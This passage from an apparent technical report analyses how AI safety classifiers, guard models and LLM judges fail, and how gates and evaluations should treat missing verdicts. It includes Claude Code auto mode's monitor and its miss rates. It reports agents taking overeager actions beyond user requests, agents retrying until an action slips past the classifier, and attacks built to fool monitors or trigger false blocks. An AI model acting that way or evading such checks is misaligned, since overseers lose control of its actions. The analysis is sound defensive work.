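OpenAI keeps the fields in the order of the schema and requires every field to be present. Anthropic puts required fields first and optional ones after them. Suppose a developer lists an optional `explanation` before a required `verdict`. Claude will write the verdict first:

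```json
{
  "verdict": "safe",
  "explanation": "The user asks about a lock on his own flat."
}
```

The JSON is valid and the program works as before, but the model no longer writes its explanation before its verdict. Marking both fields as required restores that order.

If the explanation comes before the verdict, a reply that gets cut off is more likely to lack a verdict, because the explanation uses up tokens first. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation.

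Another option is to let the model reason in ordinary text and apply the schema only to the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that does this in a single reply, which added fewer than 15 tokens in their tests. A second method sends the reasoning to a model in a separate call, which nearly doubles the number of tokens.

None of these studies compares the two orders for safety verdicts. Cook and Song tested a related choice, whether a model should state its confidence before or after its label. Accuracy was nearly the same (71.9% and 72.2%). The confidence was somewhat more useful when it came after the label, with an AUROC of 0.66 instead of 0.62. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most methods that calculated confidence from token probabilities beat both,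 at around 0.74 to 0.77. Token probabilities are therefore a better basis for setting a threshold than a confidence number that the model writes.

### Does the format make the judgement worse?

The dispute began when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats can reduce performance on reasoning tasks, though it suggested that they can improve classification. On DDXPlus, a dataset of medical diagnoses, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode, perhaps because limiting it to a fixed set of answers prevented some errors. Dottxt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software, replied that the paper's comparison between constrained and unconstrained output was unfair.

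Later experiments separate the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it during decoding, which the early debate tended to mix. Lee and colleagues gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared ordinary text with four formats. Asking for a format reduced accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while enforcing it had an effect of 1.6 points. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. However, one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59.4 points on mathematics when the provider also enforced XML, but gained 2.2 points with enforced JSON, so developers should test the exact combination of model, format and enforcement they plan to use.

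Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format the same and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. They also prove that if the schema allows the correct answer, masking can't lower its probability, because it divides that probability by one or more values of Z, none of which exceeds 1. In the example with the refusal, masking raises the probability of a correct `unsafe` verdict from 4% to 40%, but it also raises the probability of a wrong `safe` from 6% to 60%. The proof concerns only how often the answer is correct, which counts a wrong answer and a missing one as equally bad. For a gate that fails closed, a wrong `safe` is much worse than no verdict.

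Most of those tests involve mathematics or puzzles. Cook and Song provide the evidence most relevant to classifiers. They tested 11 open models on five datasets, including ones of bank requests and film review sentiment. The averages below cover nine of the models.

| Form of the answer | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Label as plain text | 72.4% | 72.3% |
| Label in JSON | 72.3% | 71.5% |
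| Letter instead of label, plain text | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Letter instead of label, JSON | 68.6% | 68.3% |

Constraining the output made almost no difference, but replacing the labels with letters, so that the model has to write only one token, lowered scores by about three to six points.

Constrained decoding could fix little in this test because replies were usually readable already. In the Gemma 4 family, for example, errors fell from 0.22% in the smallest model to 0.01% in the largest. Some guard models and safety judges return unreadable replies far more often, so they might benefit more. But the test's five datasets contain no safety verdicts, and each method used only one prompt per dataset.

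Chavan tested models that did have trouble with the format. Five small models each attempted 14 tasks, such as extracting the prices from a receipt. Without constraints, four of them matched the schema on 11 to 13 tasks, and the fifth matched it on all 14. With constraints, all five matched it every time. Accuracy of the content also improved, from 77.1% to as much as 98.6% for the weakest model. Two other models had written the receipt's prices as text, such as `"$4.98"`, and the constraint made them write correct numbers instead. In the remaining errors, the models failed to do the task. One should have called two functions but called only one, which the schema allowed. Another wrote an e-mail whose body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The test is tiny, and Chavan designed the tasks by hand, but it shows that output can match a schema and still fail the task.

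Larger models also produce valid JSON more often than correct values. All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* passed the JSON check at least 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing a schema changed value accuracy by −0.7 to +3.3 points.

### Models that return only probabilities

A typed decision model avoids the format problem. It takes a text, a question and a list of options with definitions, and returns a probability for each option. Because it doesn't generate text, it can't return malformed JSON or a refusal. With two options, the probabilities add up to 1 for every input, including one the model can't interpret.

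Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *One Word Opens the Gate*, tested whether such models are good enough to guard an AI agent. They evaluated five open typed decision models and, for comparison, two sizes of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model whose label probabilities they read directly. They measured two error rates:

M = |{x : y(x) = block and d(x) = allow}| / |{x : y(x) = block}|

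F = |{x : y(x) = allow and d(x) = block}| / |{x : y(x) = allow}|

Here y(x) is the correct decision on item x and d(x) is the model's decision. M is the share of violating items that the model allows, and F is the share of permitted items that it blocks. Azizi and colleagues call allowing a violating item "fail-open", but here it counts as a missed violation, because the gate received a wrong verdict rather than none.

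The tests covered prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to take over a model), jailbreaks and toxic messages. Each had equal numbers of violating and permitted items, so accuracy equals 1 − (M + F)/2, and a model that ignores its input scores 50%. Without any attack on the classifier itself, accuracy ranged from 36% to 72%. Some of the results were:

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Missed violations (M) | False blocks (F) |
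|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | injection | 71.7% | 45.8% | 10.8% |
| LAYA-TD | injection | 60.8% | 76.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | injection | 59.7% | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | injection | 49.7% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| LAYA-ML | toxic messages | 47.1% | 9.6% | 96.1% |
| LAYA-ML | jailbreaks | 36.4% | 91.7% | 35.6% |

LAYA-TD makes very few false blocks because it allows nearly everything, while the smaller Qwen model misses almost no violations because it blocks nearly everything. Either model would look excellent to someone who saw only its better error rate. LAYA-ML blocks nearly all toxic-message items but allows most jailbreaks, so a model's result on one test doesn't predict whether it will block too much or allow too much on another.

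The wording of the policy also mattered. In a separate set of invented agent actions, two policies defined a violation by what was absent, for example a destination that "does not end in" the company's address. Azizi and colleagues report that the model missed 100% of violations under these policies. When the same rule was stated in positive terms, the model detected some of the violations. The relevant facts in that set were in clearly marked fields, and ordinary code that compared those fields with the policy made no mistakes. If a policy can be written as a comparison of this kind, a developer doesn't need a classifier to enforce it.

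Adjusting the blocking threshold couldn't fix LAYA-TD. On a policy against irreversible actions without the user's approval, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 raised false blocks from 26.0% to 70.7%, and at 0.3 the model blocked everything. The model's probabilities leave few useful thresholds to choose from, even though they look finely graded.

These results apply to open models. The test didn't include Jev, the commercial model from TypeSafe AI that introduced this interface. Cook and Song measured 78.8% accuracy for Jev on their five datasets, close to the 80.3% of the best open language model. So the interface can work well for ordinary classification, but we can't infer from this how Jev would do on safety screening.

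Azizi and colleagues also found that attackers who control part of the input can reverse many correct decisions. A common safeguard is to send the least confident decisions to a person or a stronger model, but this helped very little. When reviewers received about 10% of the items, the share of violations missed under attack fell from 60.1% to 53.8%, and random selection would have reduced it to about 54%. With 46% of items under review, 25.3% of violations were still missed, although perfect selection would have caught them all. Low confidence couldn't identify the reversed decisions because they were, on average, as far from the 0.5 boundary as the correct decisions they replaced.

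## What does failing closed cost, and when is failing open defensible?

When a safety check fails closed, every classifier fault disrupts the product. The check blocks harmless messages and stalls agents, and some users switch it off as a result. Whether failing closed is worth these problems depends on what the check protects.

The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. A classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run, and if it gives no verdict, the action usually doesn't run. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the previous default mode, users approved most commands by hand. Nearly all the evidence about auto mode comes from Anthropic's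 own documentation and product tests.

### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the user documentation, gives the order in which Claude Code decides about an action:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. Claude may read files, and edit those in the project directory, without a review. A few protected files are exceptions.
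3. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a notice and tries another way.

The classifier works in two stages. As described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter answers yes or no to the question of whether to block, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. An action that gets a "no" runs immediately. If the filter answers "yes", a slower review looks at the same material again and reasons before it answers. Anthropic measured the error rates with and without the slow review:

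| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Overeager actions missed (52 real ones) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user asked for, such as deleting branches on a shared server after a request to "clean up old branches". The slow review cuts false blocks from 850 to 40, but it also releases some dangerous actions the filter had stopped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier has also moved to a newer model since this test.

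An unreadable reply from the fast filter sends the action to the slow review, and an unreadable reply from the slow review blocks the action, according to two outside readings of the client's code: finisky's blog post *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier* and Claude Code Internals' unofficial guide *YOLO Classifier*. An action runs only if the classifier explicitly answers "no", so the parser grants permission as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Anthropic's *Error reference* confirms the block with the message "Auto mode could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety". The outside readings are the only evidence for how the client handles an unreadable reply from the fast filter.

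With this arrangement, failing closed blocks far fewer harmless actions. Suppose 1% of replies are malformed at each stage, at random. A one-stage gate would block 1% of harmless actions for that reason alone. With two stages, about 9.4% of harmless actions reach the slow review, because the filter flagged them or gave an unreadable reply. The slow review gives a malformed reply for 1% of those, so about 0.1% of all harmless actions are blocked for that reason.

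### Outages, repeated blocks and unattended runs

If the classifier's model is overloaded or the connection fails, the action doesn't run. Anthropic says Claude usually retries automatically after a few seconds. Meanwhile, it can read, search and edit files in the project, since those actions don't need a verdict. An outage therefore limits what the agent can do but doesn't stop it immediately.

What happens next depends on the kind of failure and on whether anybody is there to answer a prompt. The right-hand column of this table applies to a run started from a script, where nobody can answer.

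| What happened | User present | No user present |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked 3 actions in a row or 20 in total | auto mode pauses and the user decides | the action doesn't run; Claude keeps working |
| Conversation too long for the classifier | the user decides about that action | the action doesn't run; Claude keeps working |
| A separate safety check refused the classifier's request | the action doesn't run; Claude does other work | the same |
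| Ten responses in a row without a verdict, when Anthropic's server does the review | the turn ends with a warning | the run ends with an error |

If false blocks were random, harmless actions alone would rarely trigger the first row. At the measured false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 reviewed actions to collect 20 false blocks. But in practice they cluster. For example, if a company's own server is missing from the list of trusted destinations, the classifier may block every attempt to send something there.

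The limit on repeated blocks matters because an agent that keeps trying may eventually get something past the classifier. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, an agent with three attempts would succeed at least once 43% of the time. Attempts at the same goal are probably not fully independent. Anthropic's engineering post describes a stricter design for unattended runs, in which Claude Code ended the process when it reached the limit. In the current documentation, the action stays blocked but the agent can keep looking for alternatives.

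Some failures don't go away on their own. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, the classifier fails every time if the customer's account has no access to the model it runs on. Users soon notice because their agent can't run commands, whereas the misspelled model name in OpenAI's Guardrails library is easy to miss.

Anthropic also had to change Claude Code to distinguish missing verdicts from real blocks. Text earlier in a conversation can trigger a separate safety check, which refuses the classifier's request. Before version 2.1.225, Claude Code gave the agent the same message as for a real block and counted the failure toward the limits. Claude Code now tells Claude that the action has not been judged unsafe and that it should do something else, because a retry would fail the same way.

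The client may not always have to fail closed. Claude Code Internals describes a setting that determines whether an error blocks the action, which is the default, or sends it to the user. Anthropic controls this setting remotely. The guide is older than the current documentation, and Anthropic may have changed the mechanism since.

### Handing the decision back to a person

Anthropic's study suggests that asking the user is often not the most cautious response to a missing verdict. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding task. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

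The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing. The testers also got worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of the commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

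Anthropic ran the study itself, and the results favour its new default over the old one. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so a programmer with a production database may well be more careful. The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", which makes them easier for both people and classifiers to spot. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to fool it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

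Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

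Even if careful programmers did three times as well as the testers, they would approve more than half of the dangerous commands. So a gate that sends unreadable verdicts to a person clicking through prompts is closer to failing open than failing closed.

### What blocking costs

A false block disrupts an agent less than it disrupts a person. Claude can often reach the same goal by another route, and Anthropic says it usually needs only a single retry. A chatbot user who sees a stock refusal may not know what to change. But an unattended agent may leave a task unfinished until someone checks it in the morning.

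False blocks are also easy to mistake for correct ones. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, contained a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto's percentage is therefore compatible with all of its denials being correct or most of them being wrong.

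Users of auto mode can correct a false block by marking the action for a retry, stating clearly that they want it, or adding a trusted destination. But Anthropic explains that the list of recent denials leaves out malformed replies and refused classifier requests, so users have to find those in the conversation.

Failing closed also means the product works only when the classifier does. If the main model and the classifier are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are available about 99.8% of the time, which doubles downtime from roughly 43 to 86 minutes in a 30-day month. The increase is smaller if they share a provider and tend to fail together, because a classifier outage adds no downtime while the main model is already down. Claude Code falls between fully independent and fully shared failures. Anthropic runs both models but tracks capacity for each separately,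 so the classifier's model can be overloaded while the agent's isn't.

The classifier also delays every item it checks, even when nothing goes wrong. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, calls a guard model "a tax on every request". In Claude Code, the delay mainly affects shell commands and network access. One setting sends every shell command to the classifier, including those the user's rules would have allowed at once, which improves coverage but adds more delay.

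The most serious drawback of failing closed is that users may disable the check. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of prompts in manual mode, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all checks. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. If a quarter of users switch off a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands, it catches only 67% across all users. A classifier that catches 70% would do better if nobody switched it off. Anthropic's figures show how people react to constant prompts, though, and nobody seems to have published comparable ones for a classifier that fails closed.

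### False blocks that an attacker causes

Someone can also provoke false blocks on purpose. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this on four guard models that judge images together with text. They altered ordinary photographs in ways meant to be invisible to people, then paired each one with requests a real user might make. If a user found such a picture online and included it in a harmless request, a service could reject the request.

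The guard models wrongly flagged between 70% and 86% of the altered images, depending on the model, the dataset and the strength of the alteration, but almost none of the originals. Ordinary image processing helped only a little. On one model, compressing the images reduced the rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61.4%. The attackers could also choose which violation the models reported, and got about 80% of the images labelled as violent crime.

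The experiment has two important limits. It assumed full access to the guard model, which an attacker has for openly published models but not for most hosted services. The images also worked on only one model at a time. When Shi and colleagues showed them to a different guard model, it flagged less than 4% of them.

In this attack the gate receives a wrong verdict, so its default for missing verdicts has no effect. But if the gate fails closed, attackers can also achieve the same result with an input that makes the classifier crash, time out or return gibberish. Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may then disable the safety check, which would turn an attack on availability into one on safety.

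### When blocking is worth it

These costs can be compared in a simple formula. Take an item without a usable verdict, and let

- p be the chance that it is a violation,
- L the cost of releasing a violation, and
- C the cost of a false block.

Releasing the item has an expected cost of p × L, since it does harm only if the item is a violation. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, since it does harm only if the item was permitted. The gate should therefore block when

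p × L > (1 − p) × C

or, put differently, when L is more than (1 − p) / p times as large as C. The answer changes enormously with p:

| Item without a verdict | p | Block if L is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed reply in the example with a million messages | about 50% | 1 × C |
| Auto mode's slow review returns an unreadable reply | 1.1% | 91 × C |
| Outage unrelated to content, 1% of messages violating | 1% | 99 × C |
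| Outage of auto mode's classifier | 0.1% | 999 × C |

The two rows on auto mode assume that one reviewed action in 1,000 is dangerous, an invented figure. The fast filter sends 93.4% of dangerous actions and 8.5% of harmless ones to the slow review. Out of 1,000 actions, that is about 0.93 dangerous and 85 harmless ones, so 1.1% of the actions sent to the slow review are dangerous. If malformed replies are more common for dangerous actions, as Young's figures suggest for some guard models, p is higher and the case for blocking is stronger.

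Even in the last row, blocking seems the better choice for an agent with access to valuable systems. If the delay from a blocked command costs ten cents, blocking is worthwhile once the average dangerous command would cause more than about $100 of damage. One deleted production database could raise the average far above that. For a chatbot whose worst likely failure is a rude remark, an operator might reasonably decide that L is less than 99 × C and let messages through during an outage, while still blocking malformed replies.

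An attacker can change p. Suppose that violations make up 1% of normal traffic, but an attacker overloads the classifier and then sends enough harmful messages to make up 20% of traffic during the outage. The gate should then block once L is more than 4 × C. If a single message reliably breaks the classifier's reply, p for that message may be close to 100%. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to cause outages, so an operator can't safely estimate p from past accidental outages.

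C varies too. A false block is a nuisance in the first minute of an outage, but after six hours it may keep a customer from doing their job. For someone who asks a medical chatbot about an overdose, a false block could be as harmful as many violations. L also differs between kinds of content, so one default for everything is hard to justify.

### The case for failing open

Most arguments for failing open amount to a claim that L is small. The simplest is that the check guards against something minor. For example, a shop's chatbot may have a classifier that keeps it from discussing football, and customers shouldn't lose access to the shop because that classifier is down. Artificial Analysis similarly advises, for choosing a guard model, that consumer chat and creative tools can lean toward letting content through, while clinical tools and services for children should lean toward blocking it.

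One classifier often covers both mild and severe harms. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, checks for harassment and for sexual content involving minors in the same call, so a gate that fails open when the service is down stops screening for both. The argument for failing open on mild harms works only if the severe categories have their own check or their own default.

Some harm is also reversible, which is why auto mode doesn't review ordinary edits in the project directory. Programmers normally keep their files under version control, which records each saved version, so they can undo a bad edit. But somebody has to notice the edit first, and version control can't restore work that was never saved to it. An edit can also become dangerous later, when the agent runs the edited file. Auto mode deals with this by judging what a script would do when the agent tries to run it, but it has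 no later chance to stop an e-mail that has been sent or a password that has been published.

A stronger argument for failing open is that other layers will catch the violation. If those layers miss it with probability r, the expected loss from releasing it is r × L instead of L. With L at 1,000 × C and r at 5%, that is 50 × C. An operator could then fail open during an outage unrelated to content, where the limit is 99 × C, but should still block malformed replies if half of them concern violations.

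Anthropic commissioned a test that shows how much r can vary. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on several agents. Without the classifier or other extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. With auto mode, none succeeded, so losing the classifier for an hour would have made little difference to these attacks. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the success rate was 19.03% without a reviewer and 5.83% with one, so a missing verdict would have mattered much more. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, and the new version might perform differently.

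An operator should measure r under the conditions in which the classifier fails. Layers that depend on the same provider can go down together, and a message strange enough to confuse a guard model may also confuse the main model. It is safer to rely on a different kind of layer, such as a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses an agent can reach and works just as well during an outage. At auto mode's launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended isolated environments because the classifier would sometimes let risky actions through.

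Claude Code fails open in one place. Claude can delegate work to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. The classifier checks the task beforehand, each of the subagent's actions, and the full history at the end. If a separate safety check refuses the request for that final review, Claude still gets the subagent's results, with a warning that nobody has reviewed them and that it should treat them as untrusted. This seems defensible because the classifier has already checked each action and the warning tells Claude that the final verdict is missing, though it depends on Claude heeding the warning.

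### Between passing and blocking

A gate doesn't have to choose immediately. It can try again, ask another classifier, allow only safe actions, or put the item in a queue for a person. Each response has a miss rate m, a false-block rate f and some cost of delay D, so its expected cost is

p × m × L + (1 − p) × f × C + D

The table compares two of them, a second classifier and the user, with passing or blocking the item. It assumes that a violation is 200 times as bad as a false block, and it leaves out D. The second classifier's error rates are those of auto mode's two stages. The user's error rates are the 86.4% of planted commands that testers approved and the 3% of ordinary prompts that users reject.

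| Response | Outage unrelated to content (p = 1%) | Malformed reply (p = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2.00 × C | 100 × C |
| Block | 0.99 × C | 0.5 × C |
| Ask a second classifier | 0.34 × C | 17 × C |
| Ask a user who clicks through prompts | 1.76 × C | 86 × C |

In the outage, a second classifier is the best of the four options if the loss from the delay is less than about 0.65 × C, and asking the user is worse than blocking. For the malformed reply, blocking is the best option by a wide margin. A second classifier would have to miss fewer than about 0.5% of violations to beat it, far below any miss rate measured for auto mode. The rates come from different tests and p is invented, but the comparison shows why the same fallback can suit one kind of missing verdict and not another.

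Retrying should usually come first, since many failures last only a moment. Anthropic says a retry usually works after an unreadable reply from its classifier. Retrying can't help when the conversation is too long or the account has no access to the model, so after some failures Claude Code tells the agent whether another attempt makes sense. Retries also take time, and a gate with a one-second limit may not have enough for even one.

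A second classifier helps most if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If the concern is outages, it should run at a different provider. A different guard model would also have cleared nearly all the altered images in Shi and colleagues' experiment, because the alterations rarely worked on two models. But a second classifier that can overrule blocks will sometimes overrule a correct one, as auto mode's slow review does. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, that review is still worth having unless a missed violation does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false block. An operator with more at stake might prefer the fast filter alone and accept its 8.5% false-block rate.

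Reducing the agent's permissions lowers both L and C, which avoids much of the dilemma. During an outage, Claude Code can keep reading and editing and return to the blocked command later. For automated jobs, it has a mode that permits only reading and actions approved in advance, and refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt. A chatbot could similarly answer without access to e-mail or payments until the classifier is back. This works when the remaining actions are useful and harmless, which someone has to decide before the outage.

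A queue for human review suits items that are rare, valuable and not urgent. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a check in which a small model approved about 90% of the agent's actions and sent the sensitive ones to a colleague on Slack. The reviewer sees fewer prompts than in manual mode, which should make it easier to read each one carefully. Anthropic's data gives some support for this, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. But plans may need more changes than commands do, so the gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully.

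Some people prefer to make the riskiest decisions themselves. An engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each command by hand. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes, even though its classifier did much better than the testers in the study. The advice is consistent with that result if engineers who deliberately switch to manual review for a short time pay more attention than testers who have already reviewed dozens of prompts, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of that.

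## What should a missing verdict count as in an evaluation, a dataset or a training reward?

A gate that fails closed stops content when it has no verdict, but an evaluation only counts verdicts on responses that a model has already written. Researchers therefore have to count each missing verdict as harmful, count it as harmless or leave it out. The cautious choice depends on what they want to claim. In a data filter or training run, a missing verdict can change what a model learns.

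### A thousand responses with 80 gaps

Suppose researchers send 1,000 dangerous requests to a chatbot and use a second model, the judge, to decide whether each response is harmful. The judge labels 60 responses harmful and 860 harmless. Its other 80 replies are unreadable.

| Treatment of the 80 responses | Calculation | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as harmless | 60 / 1,000 | 6.0% |
| Drop | 60 / 920 | 6.5% |
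| Count as harmful | 140 / 1,000 | 14.0% |

Dropping the 80 responses looks neutral, but it gives the right answer only if they are harmful as often as the rest, which would mean about five of them. Let q be the share of the 80 that are really harmful. If the readable verdicts are correct, the true rate is

(60 + 80q) / 1,000

With q at 50%, the rate is 10.0%, and a report that left out the missing verdicts would understate it by about a third. A judge that refuses to discuss dangerous text, or answers it instead of grading it, could easily produce this pattern, because it would fail mostly on the responses that the evaluation is meant to detect.

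The rates of 6.0% and 14.0% are bounds, and the distance between them equals the share of unreadable replies (here 8 percentage points). The usual margin of sampling error on the 6.5% is about 1.6 points either way. Testing 10,000 responses would shrink that margin, but if the judge kept failing at the same rate, the bounds would still be 8 points apart. A report should give the number of unreadable replies and both bounds, whichever figure it puts in the headline.

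Dropping missing verdicts can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second chatbot gets 80 harmful verdicts, 915 harmless ones and 5 unreadable replies. If the researchers drop the unreadable replies, the first chatbot looks safer, with a harmful rate of 6.5% against 8.0%. But its true rate could be as high as 14.0%, while the second chatbot's can't exceed 8.5%.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how language models update probabilities, replaces each missing value with the one least favourable to the conclusion and checks whether the conclusion still holds. A developer who claims that a model is safe should likewise count missing verdicts as harmful, while a researcher who claims that an attack works should count them as harmless, even if both use the same data.

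### How much the choice matters in practice

In one evaluation, the author labelled the missing cases by hand, so we can compare the options with an answer. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, gave four open models 100 harmful prompts in English and the same 100 in Somali. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to label each of the 800 responses as refused, complied or unclear. Its safety layer declined to classify 34 of them. Dahir, a native speaker of Somali, found that 14 of those were refusals, 3 complied and 17 were unclear. The published counts give these rates:

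| Treatment of the 34 responses | Share that complied |
|---|---|
| Count as not complying | 6.0% |
| Drop | 6.3% |
| Count as complying | 10.3% |
| Use Dahir's labels | 6.4% |

Dropping the missing verdicts would have left the compliance rate almost unchanged here, while counting them all as compliance would have overstated it by more than half. Every prompt in the test was harmful, so the judge may have reacted to the prompts rather than the responses. But there were only 34 cases, and nobody could have known which method was more accurate without labelling them.

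The choice mattered much more in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, which measured how often a judge's verdict flips when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate of flips above the judge's normal variation was 7.6% when the 153 unreadable comparisons were excluded and 26.6% when each counted as a flip. Counting them as flips also lowered the paper's overall reliability score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.41 to 0.03. Publishing both figures is good practice, but 7.6% isn't the lowest possible rate. It would be about 5.8% if every unreadable comparison counted as an unchanged verdict.

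*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* recalculated each judge's error rate with unreadable ratings counted as positive, counted as negative or dropped. The error rate changed by less than 0.02 for five of the seven judges and by at most 0.061 for the other two. Dropping unreadable ratings reduced coverage, because the study's statistical model needed at least three readable ratings per item. In one setting, the smallest judge had enough for only 79 of 150 items in one dataset and 52 of 100 in the other.

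Researchers sometimes justify dropping failures by showing that they follow no obvious pattern. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of models that judge agents' tool calls, got no verdict from about 3.3% of its judge calls. Retries recovered fewer than 5% of the persistent failures, and the study left out the rest because they were spread evenly over difficulty levels and task structures. That even spread is weak reassurance, because the failures could still cluster on tool calls that the judge would have marked wrong. If a judge keeps failing on the same input, something in the input is probably the cause.

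Failure rates also differ between judges and languages. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's replies were unreadable, but almost none of another's were. With a fixed schema, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid, although a schema can also turn a refusal into a label. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that one judge's replies were nearly always readable in most settings but often unreadable when it had to reason step by step in Greek. Dropping those cases would mostly remove Greek from the results. Some judges also returned valid but empty JSON, which a count of parsing errors would not include.

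Two metrics in the same results table can treat missing verdicts differently. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests whether models can review formal mathematics, leaves failed judgements out of precision and recall but keeps them in the denominator of accuracy. Suppose a safety evaluation did the same with 50 violating and 50 harmless items. If the judge gave no verdict on 20 of the violating items and got everything else right, its accuracy would be 80%. Its recall, the share of violations it catches, would be 100%, because only the 30 violating items with a verdict would count.

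### What evaluation tools record

Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, when one of Inspect's built-in graders gives an unreadable reply, Inspect marks the result as unscored with the reason `grader_failed`. It leaves the result out of the metrics and counts it separately. Inspect treats errors, such as a lost connection, differently, and by default the first one ends the run.

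The policy includes an example with four samples: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. If the run continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, based on the two samples it could score. The accuracy on all four could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

The count of unscored samples can also leave out missing verdicts. If Inspect runs a sample twice and can read the grader's verdict from only one run, its default averaging uses that score and does not count the sample as unscored. Finding the missing verdict requires checking the scores of the individual runs.

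StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, instead tries to replace the missing verdict. Its software takes a list of judge models and, if one returns an invalid response, tries the next, according to the documentation for *strong_reject.evaluate*. The documentation doesn't cover what happens if every model fails.

With this method, different judges may score different responses, which can affect the result. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) asked three models to interpret about 5,200 code analyses that lacked a verdict line. The models gave an answer for nearly all of them, but the share they read as "vulnerable" ranged from 44% to 57%, so filling in missing verdicts with a second judge does not necessarily make the score reliable.

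Other tools make a missing verdict harder to overlook. The source code for MLflow 3.3.0, a platform for developing and evaluating AI applications, raises an error if it can't parse the judge's reply. The code in *scorer model*, from an evaluation package for the programming language R, instead returns NA, R's marker for a missing value. AWS's *Rubric Based Judge* reports an `inference_error` figure beside the scores.

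The small safety-testing tool ai-blackteam has a riskier default. If its judge fails or returns an invalid response, the tool "silently falls back" to keyword rules, according to its *How it works*. In the sample result, the judge's fields are empty but the verdict is still `PARTIAL`. Counting only the verdicts would mix keyword matches with a language model's judgements. An error message is inconvenient in a long run, but a silent mistake is worse because it can produce a false finding. For example, Zhang and colleagues first measured a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything.

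### When the tested model's own reply is unreadable

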